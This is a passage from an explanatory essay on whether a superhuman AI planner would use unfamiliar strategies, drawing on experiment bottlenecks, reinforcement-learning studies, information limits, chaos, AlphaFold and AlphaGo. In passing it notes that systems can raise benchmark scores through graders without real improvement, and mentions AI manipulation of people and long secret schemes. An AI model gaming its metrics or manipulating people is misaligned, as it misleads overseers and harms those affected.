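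Reed gives two reasons to doubt that an AI company could simulate the missing practice. One is that a system needs a reliable way to tell whether it is improving. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software, but according to Reed, the people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. A system could therefore keep raising its score without getting better at the job. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

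His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they will pay for only when they choose, so no simulator can contain the answer beforehand. Reed has had a similar experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing his strategy, and about five minutes into the game it no longer fits what the other players are doing.

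The argument is much weaker for physical engineering than for markets, politics and war, where results depend on what other people want and do. Engineers already simulate many machines from known physical laws. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that AIs have sometimes learned to control robots using simulation alone. Reed himself thinks present AI could help design better drones, but he doubts that a later system could design a superior one from start to finish without reports from people at the front or data from the crashes of its first prototypes.

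A different objection, from a reader of bturtel's post, is that minds differ in how much they can draw from the same information. Nobody has compared all the data humans have collected, and those data almost certainly contain patterns no human has found. The objection is plausible, and it weakens the claim that an isolated AI would learn nothing new. But a pattern in old data is often only a lead. Suppose an AI notices in hospital records that patients who take a certain blood-pressure drug rarely develop a certain cancer. The drug might prevent the cancer, or doctors might tend to prescribe it to people who were already at low risk. If the records don't show how doctors chose their patients, somebody has to run a trial to find out which explanation is right.

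Neither bturtel nor Reed argues that an AI with access to the world would stay close to known methods. A planner finds unfamiliar strategies by exploring, and learns from feedback which ones to keep. A system that runs laboratories, sells products and watches the results would do both. If bturtel and Reed are right, AI plans should become less familiar as AI spreads through the economy.

### Human writing covers the methods humans have

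Even a planner that can run experiments may be better at using known methods than new ones. Tom Davidson, writing about AI systems that do AI research, calls the resulting disadvantage a *paradigm tax* in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

Today's AI systems know a great deal about the Transformer, the type of neural network that most of them use, because they trained on the original research paper and on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use Transformers in different settings. When an AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, no such body of text will exist. An AI that matches human researchers on the techniques it inherited may therefore do worse than they do on the techniques it invents.

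An AI that invents a technique could write a paper about it and add the paper to the next system's training data. Davidson thinks this would help only a little, because present systems learn much less from each example than people do. To teach the technique properly, the AI would have to produce many varied examples of its use. AI companies can pay for that, or they can find training methods that need fewer examples. Both options use some of the effort that would have gone into the next invention.

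A company will accept the tax when the new technique is worth it. Otherwise, Davidson says, it will "steer away from promising new techniques altogether." Suppose a new technique would give results 20 percent better than the old one if the AI understood both equally well, but poor understanding of the new one reduces those results by 30 percent. The AI would then get 84 percent of what the old technique gives (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). A sensible planner would keep using the old technique, even though it knows of a better one.

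Of the three arguments, this one most directly links a shortage of data to a preference for known methods. Davidson applies it only to AI research, but the same reasoning should hold for a planner in medicine or engineering that learned mainly from textbooks and case reports.

Davidson also describes a "human-quality ceiling". AI companies have improved their training data by filtering out bad text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building practice tasks from software people wrote. These methods all draw on existing human skill. To go beyond the best humans, an AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

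### Why Davidson does not expect data to stop progress

Davidson thinks both these problems will slow AI progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements in AI would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If data shortages make each one take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress is slower, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly produce better ones without needing many more chips.

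The calculation assumes that the handicap is about the same at every step. Davidson's reason is that little has been written about any technique when it is new. The handicap could also grow, for instance if each technique builds on earlier ones that the AI never fully understood. Davidson expects it to shrink, because better learning methods would eventually let AI master new ideas from few examples, and the paradigm tax would then disappear.

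He also answers people who doubt that learning methods developed in a data centre would work outside it. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that produces a *trained network*. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both. Similarly, evolution shaped the human capacity to learn for life on the savanna, yet people now use it to study string theory. Wolpert could still be right that some of nature is beyond humans, since a learning algorithm can work on many subjects and still fail at some.

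Reed anticipated this reply and asks how automated researchers could judge which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Davidson proposes that they develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as accounting software and computer games, and on a few real tasks. He thinks an algorithm that works on all of these will probably work on other tasks too. This seems a reasonable way to find a good general learner, although digital tasks are alike in giving quick and fairly clear results.

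A better learning algorithm still needs data. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for both chess and Go, but the program had to learn Go by playing a great many games against itself. Davidson accepts this and estimates how quickly AI companies could collect real-world data. If 1,000 people in some occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. He guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

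Those recordings would show people using known methods. They could teach an AI to do a chemist's job as chemists do it now, and the AI might notice improvements that the chemists had missed. But no recording can show what happens in a reaction that no chemist has run. Davidson's estimate therefore counts against the view that AI will be slow to take over existing jobs, but it gives no reason to think new methods will become easier to test.

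### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

The paradigm tax matters less if AI systems can acquire skills that were absent from their training text. The main candidate for teaching them such skills is *reinforcement learning*. A *base model*, which is a language model trained only to predict text, attempts problems, a checker marks its answers, and the training makes successful ways of answering more likely. In 2025, two groups disagreed about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably.

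*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. Each model got many attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right. This measure can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time will usually fail on its first try but has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

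The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models better at picking solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. Models that learned by imitating a stronger model did gain new ways of reasoning.

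A group at the chip company Nvidia replied a few weeks later with the paper *ProRL*. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Its success rate on a first attempt rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and about 55 on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had.

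The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The *ProRL* group also found tasks, especially in mathematics, where the trained model did no better than the original, or even did worse, when both had many attempts. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to strengthen existing abilities on problems the model has already partly learned, though it may add new ones when the training is long and the problems are unfamiliar. Both groups used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their results are weak evidence about what the method can do at larger scale.

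Writers in 2026 still disagree about what reinforcement learning achieves. According to Forethought's analysis, it can already produce examples better than human ones, but the skills it teaches still seem to carry over poorly to other kinds of task. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, where an engineer may spend a week on a task that corrects one observed weakness. He thinks AI companies would have shown better evidence of broad transfer by now if they had it. The lack of such evidence is a reason to doubt broad transfer, though companies don't publish everything they find.

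The dispute also matters less than it seems to for the question of unfamiliar strategies. A base model can produce sentences and proofs that nobody has written, so even a system that only selects among its base model's outputs could find a new combination. Both experiments also used problems whose answers a checker could mark at once. Neither group tested whether a model could discover a fact about the world absent from its training text, because that would have needed a laboratory.

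### Slower plans and more conventional plans

Bottlenecks such as delays and shortages of data can slow a planner down without making its plans more conventional. If the planner would otherwise choose an unfamiliar method, they push it to a known one only if they hinder the unfamiliar method more, by enough to cancel its advantage.

A known method usually comes with a record of how it performed, while a new method still has to be tested. Whether this difference is enough to change which method a planner chooses varies from case to case.

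The imaginary drug from the previous section cures either 90 percent of patients or nobody, while the standard drug cures 60 percent. The planner would need to be at least two-thirds sure of its theory to justify choosing the new drug. If it thinks the theory is as likely to be right as wrong, it should give the standard drug to a patient who needs treatment today.

Now suppose the planner is responsible for 100,000 patients a year over ten years, and a trial takes two years. If it never tests the new drug, it cures 600,000 people. If it uses the standard drug during the trial and then switches to the better of the two, it can expect to cure 720,000, leaving aside the cost of the trial and the few patients who take part. If the trial takes eight years, the expected number falls to 630,000. The longer trial eliminates three-quarters of the gain, but testing the new drug is still the better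 plan.

Slow experiments give a planner the most reason to use known methods when a decision is urgent or will be made only once. They give it much less reason when it can test a strategy once and then use it for years. The harm an error could do also matters, as Narayanan points out. A planner loses little if an idea fails in a computer test, but a failed experiment on a power grid could leave a city without electricity.

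Unfamiliar strategies do not always need more testing. Amodei observes that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a drug cures 65 percent of patients when the standard one cures 60 takes about 1,500 patients in each group. Showing that it cures 90 percent takes about 30 in each group. A planner with a radically better treatment could therefore prove its benefit faster than one with a small improvement to a familiar drug, though it would still need larger studies to find rare side effects. The mRNA vaccines against Covid, which used a new technology and worked very well, were approved in nine months.

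The leading writers on bottlenecks mostly defend the claim about speed. Amodei expects discoveries in biology to come ten times as fast, although the examples in his footnote are mainly better versions of existing tools, such as a more selective CRISPR. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over decades. But he compares the present to the 1760s, when nobody could have predicted electricity or computers, and thinks people today cannot usefully reason about a world of companies run entirely by AI. Reed thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in fifty years. None of them predicts that AI will keep using current methods.

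Davidson's paradigm tax gives planners a reason to avoid new methods, but he expects it to fade as AI systems learn to master ideas from fewer examples. Human rules could favor known methods for longer. A hospital or building inspector will usually approve an established method sooner than an unfamiliar one, even if both would work equally well, and a planner with a deadline would take the approval time into account.

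Even where planners prefer known methods, the set of known methods will change. A strategy that relies on a new regularity becomes a known method once people have used it and seen the results. An AI in 2040 might therefore build nearly all its plans from methods known at the time, but an engineer from 2026 might recognise few of those methods.

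## How far reasoning can replace experiments

A planner whose best idea depends on an undiscovered fact needs evidence for that fact, either from a new experiment or from further reasoning about existing observations. Supporters of the strong-optimization view expect reasoning to provide much of that evidence, while supporters of the bottleneck view expect it to soon exhaust what those observations can show.

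Yudkowsky made the case that reasoning can replace many experiments in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second. Each becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, so people can record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after a month and a half, when people have about 4.2 million bits.

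The string describes a grid. After years of work, scientists are left with two theories: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to a simple rule. Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to discredit the automaton theory. Physicists have to revise their equations after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. People eventually conclude that slow and rather dim aliens are running their universe as a simulation. They trick the aliens and escape, which takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

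Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

The story vividly illustrates how much careful people could learn from very little data, but its moral overlooks a limit that the story also contains. The best minds on Earth think for years without being able to decide between two theories, until 128 new bits of data settle the question. Before the humans escape, they also read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments the aliens had already done.

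### What a falling apple leaves open

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disputes the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He grants that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the AI could infer that it is a solid three-dimensional object. From a third frame, the AI could learn that the apple's speed can change. Each later frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

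The frames also fit many explanations besides gravity. The camera could be on a steadily accelerating spaceship. The ground could exert the same pull on everything, or objects could simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so anyone who prefers simple theories would find it less plausible than its rivals.

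A second apple would not help, because two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a gravitational force of only about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze exerts about 0.02 newtons on an apple by titotal's estimate, several billion times as much. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a delicate balance, a very heavy ball and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

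This disagreement is partly about words, because Yudkowsky said that the AI would consider general relativity, and titotal mostly shows that the AI could not confirm it. The spaceship example even supports Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein started toward the theory with the thought that a person in a closed, accelerating box would feel just what a person standing on Earth feels. But to rely on a theory in a plan, a planner needs a reason to believe it over the alternatives.

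Yudkowsky and Soares give a stronger example from Einstein's work in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Astronomers photographed a solar eclipse in 1919 and found that the sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts. They argue that careful thinkers did not have to wait for the photographs. Before Einstein developed the theory, astronomers had already recorded a drift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explains and Newton's theory does not.

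Reasoning really could replace the eclipse expedition in that case, because astronomers had already made another suitable measurement. Through centuries of precise telescope observations, they had found a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of only about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal and Yudkowsky disagree less on this point than they seem to, since titotal also thinks an AI with the same observations could have found the laws of physics much faster than humans did.

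As titotal says, a real planner would not be confined to a webcam. It could look up general relativity in a textbook. The falling apple example is useful only as a model of problems at the edge of human knowledge, where no textbook has the answer and perhaps nobody has made the right measurement.

### How many tests a planner needs

Yudkowsky accepts a theoretical limit on what anyone can learn from data, and he states it in his story. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Picking one hypothesis out of 2^k equally likely ones therefore takes at least k bits. For 1,024 (2^10) hypotheses, it takes at least 10 bits.

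The bits also have to be relevant. The rule for updating beliefs, Bayes' theorem, makes this precise for any two hypotheses A and B:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

If A and B predict the data equally well, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how much data there is or how long the planner thinks. A single webcam frame holds millions of bits, more than it takes to write down a simple law of physics, but it may contain no evidence about whether the camera is on Earth or in a spaceship.

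Suppose a planner has a library of a million compounds, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium, and it has no idea which. Finding that one takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Its only test gives a yes or a no, and the answer is wrong 10 percent of the time. Such a test yields at most

1 + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Dividing 19.9 by 0.53 gives 37.5, so the planner needs at least 38 tests to identify the compound reliably. A lucky guess could identify it in fewer, but no amount of intelligence would let the planner do so reliably with 10. Real procedures need more than 38 because they rarely get the maximum information from every test.

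A more intelligent planner can get much closer to that minimum. In the simpler case where a test is never wrong, a chemist who tries one compound at a time needs about half a million tests on average, because almost every answer is the "no" she expected. A better chemist numbers the compounds in binary, which takes 20 digits, and prepares 20 dishes. She puts every compound whose first digit is 1 into the first dish, every compound whose second digit is 1 into the second dish, and so on. If the bacteria die in a dish, the matching digit of the right compound's number is 1, and if they survive, it is 0. She therefore needs only 20 tests, and she can run them all on the same afternoon.

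Testing compounds in mixtures assumes that they still work when mixed and diluted, which is often false. But Yudkowsky and Soares suggest saving experiments in a similar way, by running many complicated tests at once and using extra thought to untangle the results. They also point out that engineers work differently when tests are expensive. Programmers try things constantly and fix what breaks, but the builders of a space probe cannot keep launching new ones, so they spend years getting the design right and pack as many experiments into the probe as they can.

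Prior knowledge also reduces the number of tests. If published chemistry lets the planner narrow the million compounds to 1,000 equally likely ones, it needs only 10 bits, or at least 19 of the unreliable tests. A better instrument can reduce the number further, since one measurement with 1,000 distinguishable readings can supply up to 10 bits. The limit is on information, so it does not by itself determine how many days or dollars the tests will take.

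If existing data do not contain the information a planner needs, the planner has to collect it, as the bottleneck view holds. Davidson expects future AI systems to have better sample efficiency, but that cannot reduce the data they need below the minimum the problem requires. Yudkowsky is also right that people usually use far more data than that minimum. Kaj Sotala makes the same point about prediction in general in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*

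Nobody knows how much information about, for example, Alzheimer's disease already lies unused in the world's journals and hospital records. If there is enough, a planner could go straight to a treatment that would astonish doctors. Otherwise, it would have to start with experiments, as they do.

### When the laws are known but the calculation is too long

Sometimes a planner has all the laws it needs and still cannot work out what follows from them. In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary matter. In principle, it determines the properties of any material, including materials nobody has made.

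An exact solution would assign a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. Each electron needs three coordinates, which makes 84. Even with only 10 possible values for each coordinate, a computer would have to store 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

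Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular method, density functional theory, is based on how densely electrons fill each part of the material and leaves out most of the detail about how they avoid one another. Its simplest version is fast but often gets the *band gap* of a semiconductor wrong by a factor of two. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, and it determines the color of an LED, for example. A more careful method called GW is much more accurate, but it can still be off by around 10 percent for simple materials such as zinc oxide. Its running time also grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so if a calculation with 100 electrons takes 100 minutes, one with 10,000 takes about 19,000 years.

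A superhuman planner would probably find better approximations, and it might have quantum computers, which suit this kind of problem. Nobody knows how much better the approximations can get. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created Mathematica, argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that predicting what they will do takes about as much computation as the systems themselves go through. He thinks this limits AIs as much as people. But in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* he adds that every such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility," where shortcuts exist. On his account, science progresses by finding these pockets. A planner could find more of them than humans have, although we can't tell beforehand from his argument whether a useful one exists for a particular problem.

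Planners often don't need exact answers. Materials scientists use a rough calculation to discard most of a long list of candidates and a slower one to discard most of the rest, then make the few that remain. The rough calculation only has to rank good candidates above bad ones more often than chance would.

Experiments can also replace calculations. The electrons in a real crystal obey Schrödinger's equation whether or not anyone can solve it, so a person can make the crystal and measure its band gap even when no computer could calculate it. When a calculation is hard, a planner with a laboratory therefore has a reason to make the unfamiliar material and measure it rather than fall back on familiar ones.

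Known laws also leave out facts about particular things. Schrödinger's equation does not specify which impurities are in a given piece of silicon, or which bacteria live in a given patient's gut. Somebody has to measure those, even if computing power is unlimited.

### Why both sides claim AlphaFold

The most famous shortcut an AI has found is for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Calculating that shape from the forces between atoms takes an enormous amount of computing power. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which used an ordinary amount of computing power to predict the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as a laboratory could measure them.

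In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats AlphaFold as an answer to critics who used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized supercomputers. He remarks that people say this less often since AlphaFold. It predicted protein structures without simulating the physics, which the critics had assumed a planner would have to do. Instead, it learned regularities in the shapes of proteins that nobody had been able to write down, from data that biologists had had for years. This is good evidence that old data can contain far more than experts have learned from them.

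AlphaFold is equally good evidence for the view that experiments are the bottleneck. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured and deposited since 1971 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Measuring a single structure could take months or years. AlphaFold also relied on large collections of gene sequences from related organisms, which help because two positions in a protein's chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded shape. Its predictions get worse when it has few related sequences to compare.

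AlphaFold replaced experiments on new proteins only because people had already measured the structures of many thousands of others. It is weaker evidence on whether a planner could discover a mechanism that nobody has observed, because there would be no past measurements of that mechanism to learn from. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's shape, and a drug designer who knows the shape still has to find out whether a molecule that fits it will cure patients.

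People who disagree about how far reasoning can replace experiments could learn more from AlphaFold by asking how few protein structures a better system would have needed. If a future system reached the same accuracy after training on only 500 structures, that would suggest that better reasoning could have replaced most of the half-century of laboratory work behind AlphaFold's training data. If it still needed 100,000, most of that work was necessary.

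### Forecasts in a chaotic world

As with the weather, small errors can quickly ruin a forecast of any chaotic system, even if the planner knows all the laws and has plenty of computing power. If errors grow at a constant rate λ, the forecast stays useful for a time of about

T = (1/λ) × ln(largest error the planner can tolerate ÷ error in its first measurement).

The length of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days to the forecast. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

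Pinball is much harder to predict. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold better measurement would let a player predict about four more bounces.

For weather, reducing the initial error extends a useful forecast by even less than the logarithm predicts. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (Brisch and Kantz, 2019) points out that small errors grow faster than large ones, because clouds change within minutes or hours while a high-pressure area lasts for days. The paper gives the growth rate as a × E^(−β), where E is the size of the error and a and β are constants. At this rate, the length of a useful forecast has a maximum, however small the initial error is. When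 Brisch and Kantz fitted the constants to published results from an American weather model, the maximum was 15 to 16 days.

With Brisch and Kantz's constants, a weather forecast whose initial error is a fifth of the largest possible error lasts about 10 days, roughly what forecasters manage now. A thousandfold improvement in measurement extends it to just under 16 days, a gain of about 6 days instead of 20. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Brisch and Kantz read their data off another paper's graph.

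A later experiment has called the two-week limit into question. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of forecasts that they adjusted over 32 days, some skill remained until day 33.

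But Vonich and Hakim could find those starting conditions only because they already knew what the weather had done. When they put the same conditions into a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so some of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's faults. They leave open whether forecasters could ever find such conditions in time to use them. Their result weakens the claim that nature limits forecasts to two weeks, but it doesn't yet give a planner a way to forecast next month's weather.

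The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet humans make plans that work in the same chaotic world. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is. The post adds that people can sometimes control a system they cannot predict. For example, a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

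A planner that can measure and correct as it goes needs to forecast only as far as its next correction, however unfamiliar its methods are to humans. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast of next week's weather. Chaos is a much greater obstacle to a plan that has to run for months without correction, such as a secret scheme that depends on exactly what a hundred people will do next spring.

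Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson suggest that if the brain amplifies tiny disturbances, some human behavior will be unpredictable to any intelligence, which would make it harder to control a person precisely over the long term. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole works this way. Even if it does, advertisers succeed without predicting any single customer's behavior, because they only need to know what most people will do.

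### Choosing among a billion uncertain options

A planner that lacks data, uses rough calculations or faces a chaotic system may make badly wrong estimates. When it compares unfamiliar strategies with familiar ones, it is usually comparing a huge number of poor estimates with a few good ones. A toy model, made for this reference with illustrative numbers, helps show which estimates it should trust.

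The planner cannot see an option's true value, only an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. True values follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The errors have an average of 0 and a typical size (standard deviation) of s. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate among n options.

Write m(n) for the largest value one can expect among n draws from the standard normal distribution. It is 3.24 for a thousand draws and about 6.1 for a billion. The estimates are more spread out than the true values, by a factor of √(1+s²), so the highest estimate will be about m(n) × √(1+s²). But an option can get a high estimate by being good or by being lucky, and on average only a fraction 1/(1+s²) of the estimate is real. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of the option the planner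 picks:

m(n) / √(1+s²)

The planner has 1,000 familiar options, which it evaluates with little error (s = 0.5), and a billion unfamiliar ones. The table shows how well it does with the unfamiliar options at different sizes of error.

| Options | Error s | Highest estimate | Expected true value of that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 billion unfamiliar | 1 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
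| 1 billion unfamiliar | 1.85 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 billion unfamiliar | 3 | 19.3 | 1.9 |

Let s be the size of the planner's errors about unfamiliar options, relative to the real differences between those options. If there are a million times as many unfamiliar options as familiar ones, the planner should choose an unfamiliar option when s is about 1 and a familiar one when s is 3. The two choices are equally good near s = 1.85.

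In this model, accuracy matters far more than the amount of search. At s = 3, the planner would have to examine more than 10^19 unfamiliar options before the best-looking one was worth as much as the best-looking familiar one. If s fell to 1.8, the original billion would be enough. So a planner would still have reason to be conventional if it were superhuman only in how many designs it could generate, but not if it were superhuman in judging them. Supporters of the strong-optimization view usually have in mind a planner with superhuman judgment.

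The estimates in the third column of the table can mislead a planner. At s = 3, the best unfamiliar option appears to be worth 19.3 and the best familiar one 3.6. A planner that takes these estimates at face value will choose the unfamiliar option and get 1.9 on average, when it could have had 2.9. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. The option that looks best is usually one whose value the planner has overestimated, and the more options it compares, the larger the overestimate. A search that uses a faulty simulator has the same problem, since it tends to find the designs that the simulator overrates most.

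The planner can correct for this by dividing each estimate by 1+s² before comparing them. This turns 19.3 into 1.9 and 3.6 into 2.9, and the planner chooses correctly. But it has to know how large its errors are, which it learns by checking past estimates against results. Sotala describes research by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among weather forecasters and chess masters but little among stock brokers and parole officers. One difference was that forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A planner assessing untried strategies is more like a parole officer. It has had no chance to learn how unreliable its estimates of them are, so it may choose exotic plans too often.

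The model so far assumes that unfamiliar options are as good on average as familiar ones. That is generous to the unfamiliar ones, since people have spent centuries discarding methods that failed. If the average unfamiliar option is worse by 1, the typical difference between options, the planner should choose an unfamiliar option only if s is below about 1.2. If it is worse by 2, s has to be below about 0.75. If it is worse by 3.2 or more, the planner should choose a familiar option even if it can judge unfamiliar ones perfectly.

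The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. Familiar methods may be similar in value, while unfamiliar ones range from useless to highly effective. If the true values of unfamiliar options are spread twice as widely around the same average, the best-looking one is worth about 6.8 even at s = 3, and the planner should easily choose it. Whether a planner would choose unfamiliar methods depends more on which assumption is closer to the truth than on how clever the planner is, and nobody knows which is closer for a field like medicine.

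The errors may also be correlated. If the planner's model of how the liver breaks down drugs is wrong, it will overrate thousands of drugs, and comparing more of them will not reveal the mistake.

All these results assume the planner has to choose without testing anything, and testing changes them a lot. Under the original assumptions with s = 3, a planner that can't test should prefer a familiar option. If it can accurately test each of the ten unfamiliar options that look best, the best of those ten will have an expected true value of about 3.3, slightly more than the planner could get from the familiar options even if it knew the exact value of all 1,000. With a hundred tests, the expected value rises to about 4.1.

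## Evidence from board games

Board games offer better conditions for the strong-optimization view than almost any other kind of problem. A program knows every rule, so it can simulate the game exactly. Every finished game has an exact result, and playing one uses little electricity. If powerful search had failed to go beyond human methods in chess or Go, there would be little reason to expect it to do so in medicine.

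These games also leave plenty of room for new strategies. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) dates the earliest rulebooks for the modern game to 557 CE. Yet the first seven moves alone allow about 94 quadrillion different sequences, even when rotations and mirror images are counted as the same.

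### How a program teaches itself

DeepMind's first famous Go program, AlphaGo, began by learning from human games. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with only the rules. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes the training, which repeats a short cycle:

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, looks at a position. It gives each legal move a probability and forecasts the result of the game.
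2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches through likely continuations and uses the network to judge where they lead. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess moves closer to the search's choice, and its forecast moves closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

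David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes this as stacking millions of "micro discoveries" on top of one another. Games provide the chain of improvements that the strong-optimization view depends on, because the program receives the result of each game.

### Move 37 and the corner patterns

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Silver's explanation that the move was shocking because Go players learn from childhood to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the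 researcher Marc Lanctot and his colleagues spent the next hour or two debating what the plan could be.

According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move it chose. The program therefore had a model of human play and departed from it, which shows that a system trained on human examples need not stay close to them. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but playing against itself led it to choose a move that those games made very unlikely.

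AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Silver, one of its developers, recalls that during its 40 days of training it discovered all the *joseki* that humans played, the standard corner sequences that players had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favor of its own sequences, which professionals have since studied and use in top competitions. Silver is describing his own system from memory, so "all" may be an overstatement.

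Another version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's reaction, that computers had told humans they were "completely wrong" about Go. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. But AlphaGo Zero had never seen human games, and it would be unlikely to arrive at the same corner sequences as human players if they had been completely wrong. People had probably found many good strategies and missed some better ones.

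### AlphaZero's agreement with human chess

AlphaZero learned chess from scratch and reached many of the same conclusions as human players. After about an eighth of its training, it valued the pieces much as chess books do. It also settled on popular openings. When White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares, AlphaZero came to put 80 percent of its probability on four of Black's 20 legal replies, all of which human players have long favored.

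AlphaZero arrived at these openings differently from human players. Almost all recorded games from 1400 to 1800 began with the king's pawn move, and players only gradually accepted other first moves. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike and then narrowed them down.

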